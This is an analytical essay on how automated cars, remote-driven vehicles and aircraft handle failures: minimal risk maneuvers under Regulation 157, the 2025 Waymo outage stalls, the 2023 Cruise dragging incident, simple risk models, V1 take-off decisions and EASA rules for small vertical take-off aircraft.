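Regulation No. 157 originally limited lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. It now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the maneuver. The car must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be in its own lane. In Smith's terms, this is still the attainable condition. But the lane-change rule prevents manufacturers from selling a system for speeds above 60 km/h that could never reach the shoulder.

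The car must normally wait 3 seconds after the maneuver begins before it starts to change lanes. It can start sooner if a fault or the end of the shoulder requires it, or if it can change lanes as safely as in normal driving. It has to switch from hazard lights to indicators so that other drivers can see which way it is going. It should also keep its sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² or less, not counting what the curve of the road adds.

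Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s in the lane next to the shoulder and has to move 3.5 metres sideways. If it accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for half of that distance and decelerates at the same rate for the other half, the move takes 2√3.5, or about 3.7 seconds. Suppose also that it indicates for 3 seconds before its wheels cross the line, which they reach 1.3 seconds into the sideways movement. The car is then fully on the shoulder 8.4 seconds after the maneuver began. If it starts braking only then, at 4 m/s², it stops about 16 seconds and 366 metres from the start of the maneuver. An in-lane stop from the same speed takes less than half the time and less than a third of the distance.

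Braking earlier helps. At 2 m/s² from the outset and 4 m/s² once on the shoulder, the car needs about 12 seconds and 204 metres. But if it started in the middle of the motorway, it also has to cross a lane of moving traffic, and the slower it goes, the larger the gap it needs. The regulation says how hard the car may force an approaching driver to brake, which implies a minimum gap of

*gap* = Δ*v* · *B* + Δ*v*²/(2*A*) + *v* · *C*

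where *v* is the speed of the automated car and Δ*v* is how much faster the other vehicle is approaching. *A* is the braking that the car may impose, 3.7 m/s². *B* is the time before the other driver starts to brake, which is 0.4 seconds if the sensors have had a full view of the approaching vehicle for at least a second. *C* is the time gap that must remain, 0.5 seconds when moving towards slower traffic or the shoulder. With traffic in the next lane at 30 m/s, a car that has slowed to 20 m/s needs a gap of about 28 metres. At 10 m/s it needs 67 metres, and its rear sensors have to see at least that far.

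A shoulder stop therefore needs more of a damaged car's functions to work, and for longer. It can also be dangerous if the car has misjudged its surroundings, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in San Francisco in 2023 with a pedestrian underneath it. On a motorway, stopping on the shoulder is still usually worth the extra seconds if the necessary functions work.

### Holding still

ISO's "standstill management" covers whatever keeps the stopped vehicle in its minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium expects the method to work without power from the car. A mechanical parking brake would work without power, but the hazard lights would not, so a car whose batteries have failed may stay in place but be hard to see at night.

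Under Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping system switches off at the end of the maneuver. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

### Braking without looking

A remotely driven car has a different weak point, the mobile network through which its driver steers from a control station. No manufacturer can guarantee that the connection will hold, so many designs make the car brake to a standstill as soon as it is lost.

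*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulations mentioned earlier, which showed that this can be unsafe for the vehicle behind. The simulations started from about 186,000 moments in drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. In the simpler of the two driver models, the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and then braked at a constant 3.41 m/s². The table gives the share of starting moments that ended in a collision under that model.

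| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

Their other model, in which the driver brakes more gradually, gave collision shares of up to 86%.

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide whenever the time gap between them is shorter than the second driver's reaction time. The 49% in the middle column therefore largely measures how many people on that road were driving less than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. It isn't a crash rate, because many of the moments come from the same pair of vehicles a fraction of a second apart, and the simulation doesn't model how often connections fail. Real drivers can also brake harder than 3.41 m/s², although when the researchers let both vehicles brake at 6.5 m/s²,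 with a one-second reaction time and the gradual model, 10% still collided. The results are good evidence that the hazard is real, but they give only a weak indication of its size.

Braking more gently lowers the risk of being hit from behind but raises the risk of hitting something ahead, because the car travels further before it stops. From 50 km/h, halving the deceleration doubles the stopping distance from 28 to 56 metres, while nobody is steering. One proposal has the remote driver keep a clear corridor ahead of the car at all times, but this doesn't protect traffic behind. Brettin and colleagues point out that ordinary driver assistance doesn't solve the problem either. Automatic emergency braking is designed to make imminent collisions less severe, and level 2 lane keeping needs a human supervisor, but the remote driver is no longer connected.

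In a May 2026 paper on teleoperation, Brettin and colleagues argue that a maneuver carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk maneuver. It can end in a minimal risk condition, they write, but so can any other maneuver. To minimise risk, a system has to perceive its surroundings and estimate the danger of its possible actions. On this view, a straight-line stop counts as a minimal risk maneuver only if the car assessed the situation before braking.

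In its terminology, this argument is fairly close to existing standards. ISO already expects the driving system to consider traffic when it chooses a stop, and SAE classifies a stop as failure mitigation when the vehicle's driving system is incapacitated. The argument matters more for deciding where remote driving should be allowed.

A common plan is for a remote driver to take over when an automated car meets something outside its ODD, such as a construction site. If the connection then drops, the automated system has to stop the car safely in conditions it was not designed to drive in. Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk maneuver without any connection. In their example, the automated system can handle a motorway in dry weather, and a remote driver may take over in rain because the car can still stop itself safely.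 It cannot do so in snow, so nobody may drive it remotely there, however good the network is. They allow for possible exceptions, such as rescues in natural disasters.

The rule makes the connection much less critical to safety, since the car can perform the maneuver that follows if the connection is lost. However, it also means that remote driving can no longer extend an automated car's range without limit. The car also needs a dedicated system for the maneuver, comparable to the independent backup controllers in some aircraft, whereas under ISO 23793-1 the maneuver is "not performed by a dedicated system" but belongs to the automated driving system. The researchers, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, concede that a car with such a system is in effect a level 4 vehicle. That weakens the case for remote driving as a way to avoid building a level 4 vehicle, although stopping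 the car is easier than completing the trip.

Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar limit for automated cars in general. They argue that if stopping on a stretch of road would leave the car in an unacceptable position, that stretch should probably be outside the car's ODD, even if the car can drive it without difficulty. A long motorway bridge with no shoulder might be an example.

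## What happens after the car has stopped

Other traffic can still hit a stationary car, and the car can block an ambulance or start moving again at the wrong moment. A stop therefore remains acceptable only if a person or the car itself ends it in time and in the right way. In San Francisco, a robotaxi started moving again too soon in October 2023, and many robotaxis stood still for too long in December 2025.

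### The power outage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

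Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits there for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

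Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at intersections for answers. At 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 pm the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of these stops were ordinary waits in traffic. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

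The best record of the consequences is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. It reports 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

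Fire department records describe three cases in which Waymo cars hindered crews. One car blocked traffic at the substation fire that had caused the outage, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. Another was in the path of an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third fully blocked a street leading to an active fire. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders about that car at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

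SFMTA says its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to log them. It also has trouble separating the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage. The three fire department cases are the strongest evidence because each has a location and specific times.

SAE and the EU define the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash. A robotaxi stopped in a traffic jam with its hazard lights flashing may pose little risk by that measure, because nothing nearby is moving fast enough to hit it hard. Delaying an ambulance is a different kind of harm, and of the definitions covered earlier, only BSI's, which refers to "collision or other loss", comes close to including it. A count of crashes would leave out most of what went wrong that evening.

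### Why the cars waited so long

Outside experts at first suspected that the outage had disrupted the cellular network and cut the cars off from their remote assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered this too, but also suggested that Waymo might have had no adequate system for sorting and assigning more requests than its assistants could handle. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the second explanation better. In March 2026 the company told city supervisors that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

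A queue like this can work well for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 80 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes. Each waiting car also slows the traffic around it, which may lead other cars to send requests.

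Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. The cars still had to park somewhere or drive back through the same dark intersections. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside teams or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

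Waymo has since set up an internal alert for surges in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's director of product management as saying that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This shortens the queue, but humans check fewer of the cars' decisions. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without those checks, but a human had confirmed the decision in an unknown share of them. Since July 2026, state law has required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

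The changes to the cars deal with dark traffic signals, but many cars can stop together for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed a tow. A waiting robotaxi drains its battery by running its computers and sensors, so waiting is a time-limited holding state, much like circling in an aircraft, though running out of power is far less dangerous for a stopped car.

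### The car that moved too soon

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published its report together with a technical analysis of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents.

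| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h); its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggers a degraded mode that slows the car down |
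| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The robotaxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, then set off again to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if a wheel had not slipped.

Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. It described the defect as the car attempting to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Cruise said that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

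Moving to the supposedly safer place was the harmful act. A ranking of stopping places would have put the shoulder or kerb first, because either is usually a better place to stand than a traffic lane, but it would have left out the risk of getting there, which was the whole problem in this case. Extra equipment might not have helped, since the technical analysis found no hardware or software failure. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software didn't recognise what they were. According to the analysis, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

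Koopman recommends that an automated car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified, even if the car blocks the road. He suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane quickly. If so, the effort to avoid blocking traffic contributed to the car moving too soon, but the investigation did not make this finding.

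He also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. This caution applies more to what they say about the company's motives than to the sequence in the table, which already reflects badly on Cruise.

A rule that a car must wait for a human before moving would have prevented the dragging, but nearly the same rule kept cars stopped at dark intersections two years later. After a collision, the car has good reason to suspect that moving could hurt someone, and in 2023 a human could have responded within seconds. Moving off at a dark signal is much less dangerous, and by the evening of the outage a car could wait a long time for a human to answer.

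### How long will help take?

The formula for total fallback risk shows how much the wait matters. Suppose that a stop in the lane costs 1 unit of risk to reach and 2 units for every minute the car stands there. A stop on the shoulder costs 5 units to reach, because the car has to cross traffic with a fault on board, but only 0.1 units a minute afterwards. The units are invented, and for now the risk of leaving is the same in both places, so it drops out of the comparison. After *t* minutes the totals are

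*lane* = 1 + 2*t*  *shoulder* = 5 + 0.1*t*

They are equal when 1.9*t* = 4, which gives *t* ≈ 2.1 minutes.

| Wait for help | Lane | Shoulder | Better stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 3 | 5.1 | Lane |
| 2.1 min | 5.2 | 5.2 | Equal |
| 5 min | 11 | 5.5 | Shoulder |
| 40 min | 81 | 9 | Shoulder |

The car has to choose where to stop before anyone knows how long it will wait. In this model the risk rises in proportion to the time, so the choice depends on the average wait, which a few very long waits can dominate. If help comes after 1 minute in nine cases out of ten and after 40 minutes in the tenth, the average wait is 4.9 minutes. The average risk is then 10.8 units in the lane and about 5.5 on the shoulder. A designer who considered only the usual one-minute wait would wrongly choose the lane.

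A car stopped on a motorway shoulder may have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill, which can shift the balance back towards stopping in the lane. If rejoining adds 3 units compared with setting off from a stop in the lane, the shoulder is the better choice only for stops longer than about 3.7 minutes.

As a third option, a car that can still drive can stop in the lane, wait briefly, and move to the shoulder if nobody has helped by then. If the waits have the same distribution and moving after one minute again carries a penalty of 5 units, the total penalty is 3 units in nine cases out of ten and 11.9 in the tenth. The average is about 3.9, lower than for either fixed choice.

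The pause is even more valuable after a collision, because someone can use it to check whether a person is under the car. Suppose that driving off with a person under the car does 1,000 units of harm, that waiting in the lane does 2 units per minute, and that a remote assistant would notice the person within a minute. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that someone is there exceeds 0.2%. If the assistant took half an hour, waiting would do 60 units of harm and the chance would have to exceed 6%. After a collision with a pedestrian whom the car can no longer locate, the chance is far above either figure.

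### When many cars stop at once

A fleet's yearly risk is the risk of one fallback multiplied by the number of fallbacks that year. This holds only if the stops are independent, which they aren't when a shared cause such as a power outage stops several cars.

Suppose one assistant resolves one stop a minute. A single stopped car waits one minute, but if 20 cars stop together, the last waits 20 minutes. With the same invented risk figures, the total risk for *n* cars stopping together is *n*² + 2*n* in the lane and 5*n* + 0.05*n*(*n* + 1) on the shoulder.

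| Cars stopping together | All in the lane | All on the shoulder | Lane total if the stops were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.6 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 21 | 12 |
| 20 | 440 | 121 | 60 |

Stopping in the lane is the right choice for one car but not for four or more. For 20 cars, an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk in the lane by a factor of about seven.

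The real situation was probably worse than in this model, where every car can leave as soon as an assistant gets to it. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may then spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Kröger and Brettin, who study only single, privately used cars, also note that a shoulder may not have enough room for several vehicles to stop.

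They also recommend giving each car backup systems of different designs, because identical backups can fail from the same cause. The same problem can affect a fleet. When traffic lights go out, hundreds of cars running the same software are likely to hesitate in the same way, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different moments.

A car can't detect from its own sensors that it is one of 20 in the queue, so someone who can see the whole fleet has to send it that information. Waymo's new way of marking a blacked-out region does this, but only for power outages. SFMTA wants the state to go further and require every operator to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and to test that plan with city agencies on request.

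### Who may end the stop

Once the car has stopped, someone has to decide whether it stays, rejoins the traffic or "limps" to a better place. Under European rules, this decision can fall to a remote intervention operator, a trained person who assesses the stranded car from a control centre. Kröger and Brettin compared the rules for leaving a minimal risk condition and found that they give little detail.

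| Rule | Condition for leaving the stop |
|---|---|
| EU regulation | The car's self-checks, a person on board or a remote operator must confirm that the cause is no longer present |
| German ordinance | The remote operator checks the maneuver that the car proposes and approves it, or suggests another if the car requests one |
| Swiss ordinance | If the driving system cannot leave by itself, only a driver on the spot may move the car |
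| ISO 23793-1 | Resuming always requires human interaction with the system |

The EU would apparently accept a self-check alone, while ISO always requires a person. Neither covers a car whose fault persists, or one that has lost a backup power supply but can still drive. The EU lets the manufacturer set the procedure for taking over in the operating manual.

None of these rules fits the two San Francisco cases well, and the European ones don't apply there anyway. During the outage, the signal that caused a car to stop was still dark, so the EU's condition, read literally, would have kept the car in the intersection until the power came back. It is also unclear whether a car waiting for an assistant's answer is in a minimal risk condition. Under Smith's proposed floor, a pause in an active lane would generally not qualify. The Cruise car had made an emergency stop and was moving to reach a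 minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian, so a rule about leaving that condition would not have kept it from moving.

Even with clear rules, the operator's decision would be difficult. A car stopped in a motorway lane needs attention at once, and if a fault stopped it, the operator has to judge whether it can still reach the shoulder. A car on the shoulder can often stay there until help arrives. Kröger and Brettin point out that if the car stopped for heavy rain, the operator may do better to leave it there even after the rain ends than to send it back into fast traffic. The decision is less urgent on slower urban and rural roads, because other vehicles approach more slowly and their drivers are more used to stopped cars.

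Operators get most of their information from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. They may face a sudden emergency after hours with nothing to do, or have to look after several cars at once. Kröger and Brettin call it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error relies on a human in the hardest situations. They think an improved system could take over some of this work, such as checking itself for faults and planning how to get out of the stop, but expect people to be indispensable at least while automated cars are being introduced.

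Their scenario trees, the yes-or-no diagrams mentioned earlier, were a first attempt to map these decisions. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, and with the operator responsible for it. The branches have no probabilities attached, so the trees are more useful for finding decisions that the rules overlook than for estimating risk. In some cases the operator can only leave the car in a dangerous place or make a dangerous move, and both are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin warn that this could also create legal problems.

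### Roads where every stop is a bad one

Kröger and Brettin would leave such roads out of the car's operational design domain. How much road this excludes depends on how fast help arrives. Suppose that a regulator accepts at most 20 units for a single stop, again an invented figure, and that a bridge has no shoulder. If a crew can clear the bridge in 5 minutes, a stop in the lane comes to 11 units and the bridge can stay in the domain. If clearing it takes 15 minutes, the stop comes to 31 units and the bridge must be excluded, since the limit is 9.5 minutes. The same bridge could therefore be acceptable on a quiet morning but not during a city-wide emergency, when every crew is busy. A fixed map can't reflect this change, so an operator would have to shrink the domain as its capacity to help runs out, ideally before a queue forms.

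The proposal has drawbacks. A car that can't use the bridge may need a longer route, which carries its own crash risk, or may be unable to reach some districts. Human drivers also break down on bridges, yet they are still allowed to use them. The case for the proposal also depends on how often the car would have to stop on the bridge. Kröger and Brettin suggest the idea tentatively and mention an alternative, letting the car limp a little further before it stops, although that prolongs a maneuver that is supposed to be urgent.

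Two California agencies oversee automated cars, and neither has settled the question of where stopped cars may cause trouble. San Diego's transit operator opposed an expansion of Waymo's service, arguing that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, and pointed to the outage. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion in August, after staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Staff set the objection aside because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for the safe operation of automated cars on public roads. Three months later, the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order shows that an authority can narrow a company's operating domain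 quickly, but Waymo linked it to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, not to a lack of safe places to stop.

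## What aircraft rules require in place of a stop

Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off roads where they could not stop acceptably. That rule would ground every aircraft, so aviation regulators instead require that, after a failure, an aircraft still be able to fly to a place where it can land. Failures that would prevent this must be extremely rare. Simply stopping is an option only during the take-off run, for little more than half a minute.

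### Lift, control and energy

A neutral safe state must be low-risk, reachable and lasting. Flight does not meet the last requirement, because an aircraft stays up only while it has lift, control and energy. Several ways of flying or coming down look like exceptions.

| Apparent exception | What it still needs | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Working rotors, control, energy | Lasting: the energy runs out |
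| Circling | Propulsion, control, energy | Lasting: the energy runs out, though usually later |
| Gliding | Control, height, a landing place within reach | Lasting: the height runs out |
| Autorotation | Control, height, a large enough rotor | Lasting, and for aircraft with small rotors also reachability |
| Parachute descent | Enough height for the canopy to open | Low risk: nobody can choose where the aircraft lands |

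An aircraft can glide without engine power, but it loses height as it does so. An airliner that travels 15 metres forward for every metre it sinks can cover 150 km from an altitude of 10,000 metres, and it then gets one attempt at landing. Graydon (2021), in *Implementing the right thing in future aviation systems*, cites a 1988 flight on which hail disabled both engines and the crew landed on a canal bank. That landing required working controls and a suitable bank within reach.

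In autorotation, air flowing up through a helicopter's rotor keeps it turning during the descent, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to soften the landing. Graydon points out that small rotors can't autorotate, which rules out this kind of landing for many electric aircraft that take off vertically.

A parachute comes closest to passing the third test, since little else has to work once it has opened. But the aircraft must be high enough for it to open in time, and it then drifts with the wind. It mostly protects the people on board and, according to Graydon, barely changes the risk to people on the ground.

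### The last chance to stop

During the take-off run, the crew can reject the take-off and brake to a halt on the runway until the aircraft reaches a speed called V1. The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* defines V1 in two ways. It is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to reject the take-off and still stop on the runway, and the lowest speed at which they can continue after an engine failure and be 35 feet (10.7 metres) up by the runway's end.

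Pilots and accident investigators often call V1 the "decision speed". The FAA guide describes this term as misleading, because the crew must have decided and begun to act by V1. If they only begin to decide then, they will start braking too late. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2013), V1 must be at least the speed at which the engine is assumed to fail plus the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. The FAA guide puts the minimum time allowed for this at one second.

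A simple model shows where V1 comes from. Suppose that a twin-engined airliner accelerates at 2 m/s² on both engines and 1 m/s² on one, and brakes at 3 m/s². It lifts off at 80 m/s (156 knots) and needs another 400 metres to climb to 35 feet. The crew take two seconds, at constant speed, to switch from accelerating to braking. These numbers are invented, but the acceleration is within the range that the FAA guide gives for jets. If an engine fails at speed *v*, and the crew respond at once, the total distances from the start of the run are

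*stop* = *v*²/4 + 2*v* + *v*²/6

*go* = *v*²/4 + (80² − *v*²)/2 + 400

| Speed at failure | Distance to stop | Distance to continue to 35 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m/s (117 knots) | 1,620 m | 2,700 m |
| 66 m/s (128 knots) | 1,947 m | 2,511 m |
| 72 m/s (140 knots) | 2,304 m | 2,304 m |
| 78 m/s (152 knots) | 2,691 m | 2,079 m |

On a runway of 2,304 metres, V1 is 140 knots. If the engine fails at 117 knots, the crew must stop, because they could not climb to 35 feet in time. If it fails at 152 knots, they must continue the takeoff, because stopping would take 387 metres more than the runway has.

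With a longer runway of 2,600 metres, the crew can safely stop or continue after a failure between 123 and 149 knots. With only 2,100 metres, they can do neither safely between 133 and 151 knots. AOPA, an American pilots' association, warns of this range of speeds on runways that are too short. The rules for airliners eliminate it by limiting weight, so a crew whose aircraft is too heavy for the runway has to leave fuel, cargo or passengers behind.

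V1 is a commit point, the moment after which stopping is more dangerous than going on. Some software operations have commit points too. For aircraft, certification adds a check, before the aircraft moves, that the last safe moment to stop comes no earlier than the first safe moment to continue. The calculation depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, so V1 changes from one take-off to the next.

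Small delays in braking can have serious consequences. Suppose a tyre bursts at V1 on the 2,304-metre runway, both engines keep running, and the captain decides to stop. If braking begins one second late, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at 53 knots (99 km/h), and if it begins three seconds late, at 94 knots. The model assumes perfect braking, which is unlikely with a burst tyre.

### How crews use V1

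The FAA guide counts 97 accidents and serious incidents up to 2003 in which a jet ran off the runway after a rejected take-off. The 57 accidents among them killed more than 400 people. In 55% of the 97 cases, the crew began to stop after V1, and in about 52% the aircraft could probably have continued and landed safely. Reviewers found virtually no commercial flights in which the crew chose to continue the take-off and the aircraft then could not fly.

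van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, studied 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which crews began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. This overstates the danger of a late stop, since the sample leaves out any that ended harmlessly. The judgements about individual decisions are more useful. Of the cases from 1994 onwards, 44% should have continued, but in 32% the crew were right to stop. The rest were unclear.

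The FAA guide tells crews to continue the takeoff after V1 unless they have reason to conclude that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. Recognising such an aircraft in a second or two is difficult. One captain in the study stopped after V1 because of a severe vibration, which turned out to come from a burst tyre. He had never felt anything like it and thought the aircraft could not fly safely.

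Airlines reduce the number of hard decisions by raising the threshold for stopping as the aircraft speeds up. Under the typical policies van Es describes, crews stop for any fault below about 80 or 100 knots, but between that speed and V1 they stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling. Most modern airliners also suppress some system warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet, so that crews do not make a dangerous stop over a minor fault. Airbus advises crews to continue after a single tyre failure without other damage once they are within 20 knots of V1, according to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*. The aircraft could normally still stop at that speed, but a burst tyre is a poor reason to try and makes the brakes less effective.

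The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same principle to small aircraft that take off vertically. Their take-off decision point combines a speed and a height. It is the last point from which a safe return to the take-off area is assured and the first from which the aircraft can continue after a failure. The rules allow the pilot at least 1.5 seconds to notice the failure and react. If the aircraft has no safe way to come back down, a designer can place the decision point at the bottom of the climb, which commits the crew to continuing as soon as they leave the ground.

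### Four ways to come down

EASA's rules for small vertical take-off aircraft, which carry up to nine passengers and weigh up to 5,700 kg, distinguish four outcomes after a failure.

| Outcome | What happens | Role in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Continued safe flight and landing | The aircraft flies on under control and lands at a vertiport, with no injuries and no further damage from the landing | Required of Category Enhanced |
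| Controlled emergency landing | The pilot steers to a touchdown area; the landing may damage the aircraft but should not injure occupants on a flat, solid surface | Required of Category Basic |
| Emergency landing | A crash in which occupants have every reasonable chance of escaping serious injury and can get out unaided | Crash case for designers |
| Survivable emergency landing | A crash that occupants may survive, possibly with serious injuries | Crash case for designers |

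An aircraft must be able to achieve the outcome required for its category after any failure, or combination of failures, that the rules don't class as catastrophic. The pilot may use emergency procedures but must not need exceptional skill. Both outcomes are defined to include the time on the ground until the aircraft has stopped completely and everyone has got out.

Engineers must consider the two crash cases, however improbable, so that the seats, exits and batteries give people a chance of surviving when everything else has failed. But an aircraft maker cannot meet the requirements of either category by showing that its crashes are survivable.

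Aircraft need Category Enhanced certification to carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. In *Special Condition VTOL*, which sets out EASA's reasoning, Tauszig explains that fare-paying passengers should get the highest level of protection however many others are on board, and so should people living under the flight path. Category Basic suits private flights and work such as inspecting power lines outside towns. Its protection against injury also depends more on where the aircraft comes down, since a pilot over forest may find no flat, solid surface to land on.

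A non-steerable parachute does not satisfy even Category Basic, because EASA requires the pilot to be able to steer towards a touchdown area using the remaining lift and thrust units. An aircraft drifting under a parachute could come down on a road or a roof. Designers may still fit a parachute as a last resort, but under EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024), the aircraft must first meet all its reliability targets without counting the parachute.

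A parachute could save everyone on board after a failure that would otherwise kill them. But if it earned credit, a manufacturer could fit one and then build less reliable motors, and some of the added risk would fall on people below. A parachute can also open unintentionally, which EASA notes is likely to be catastrophic on most aircraft in some phases of flight.

### Fixing the landing places before departure

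An aircraft that must reach a vertiport after a failure needs one within range, and the failure may have shortened that range. EASA therefore requires manufacturers to establish a *certified minimum performance*, a set of figures for what the aircraft can still do after the worst failures it must be able to survive. The worst failure depends on the figure. Losing a battery may reduce range the most, while losing a motor may reduce the rate of climb more. EASA calls the worst case for each figure and phase of flight the *critical failure for performance*.

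Tauszig's example is an aircraft that flies 15 nautical miles (28 km) in 15 minutes and has eight independent batteries, each with about a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in an hour. Planners can ignore combinations of failures less likely than 10⁻⁹. There are 28 possible pairs of batteries, so the chance of losing two in the same hour is about 28 × 10⁻⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is far too high to ignore. The chance of losing three is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is low enough to ignore. The critical failure for range is therefore the loss of two batteries.

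Tauszig supposes that the aircraft can fly another 4 nautical miles if this failure occurs in the first five minutes, 3 in the next five, and 2 in the last five. The pilot can therefore turn back if it happens in the first 4 miles of the route and reach the destination if it happens in the last 2. The 9 miles in between need diversion sites. One site can't cover them all, but two directly under the route would, at 7 and 12 miles from the start.

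The operator must identify these sites before the flight and check that they suit the aircraft on that day. A rooftop may be closed by high winds or too weak to hold the aircraft. Some damaged aircraft need room for a running landing instead of a vertical one. If no suitable site covers part of the route, the operator must change the route or the load, or stay on the ground. This is close to what Kröger and Brettin propose for cars, except that an aircraft must always have a landing site within reach, while a car needs a place to stop where it is. How a crew or computer should choose between reachable sites is a separate problem.

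EASA sets no limit on how often a critical failure for performance may occur, because the new technologies have too little history to support one. Tauszig writes that a diversion should therefore have no effect on safety. If nobody can estimate how often aircraft will divert, the risk of each diversion has to be close to zero.

### One failure in a billion hours

A car maker can allow some functions to fail if the car then stops safely. EASA's definition of a catastrophic failure removes this option for aircraft. In Category Enhanced, a failure is catastrophic if it is likely to kill anyone, including people on the ground, or would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Losing the fallback is therefore classed as catastrophic, and catastrophic failures have the strictest limit on probability.

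The EASA rules set the following limits per flight hour. A manufacturer does not have to calculate a probability for minor failures.

| Severity in Category Enhanced | Typical effect | Limit, Enhanced | Limit, Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
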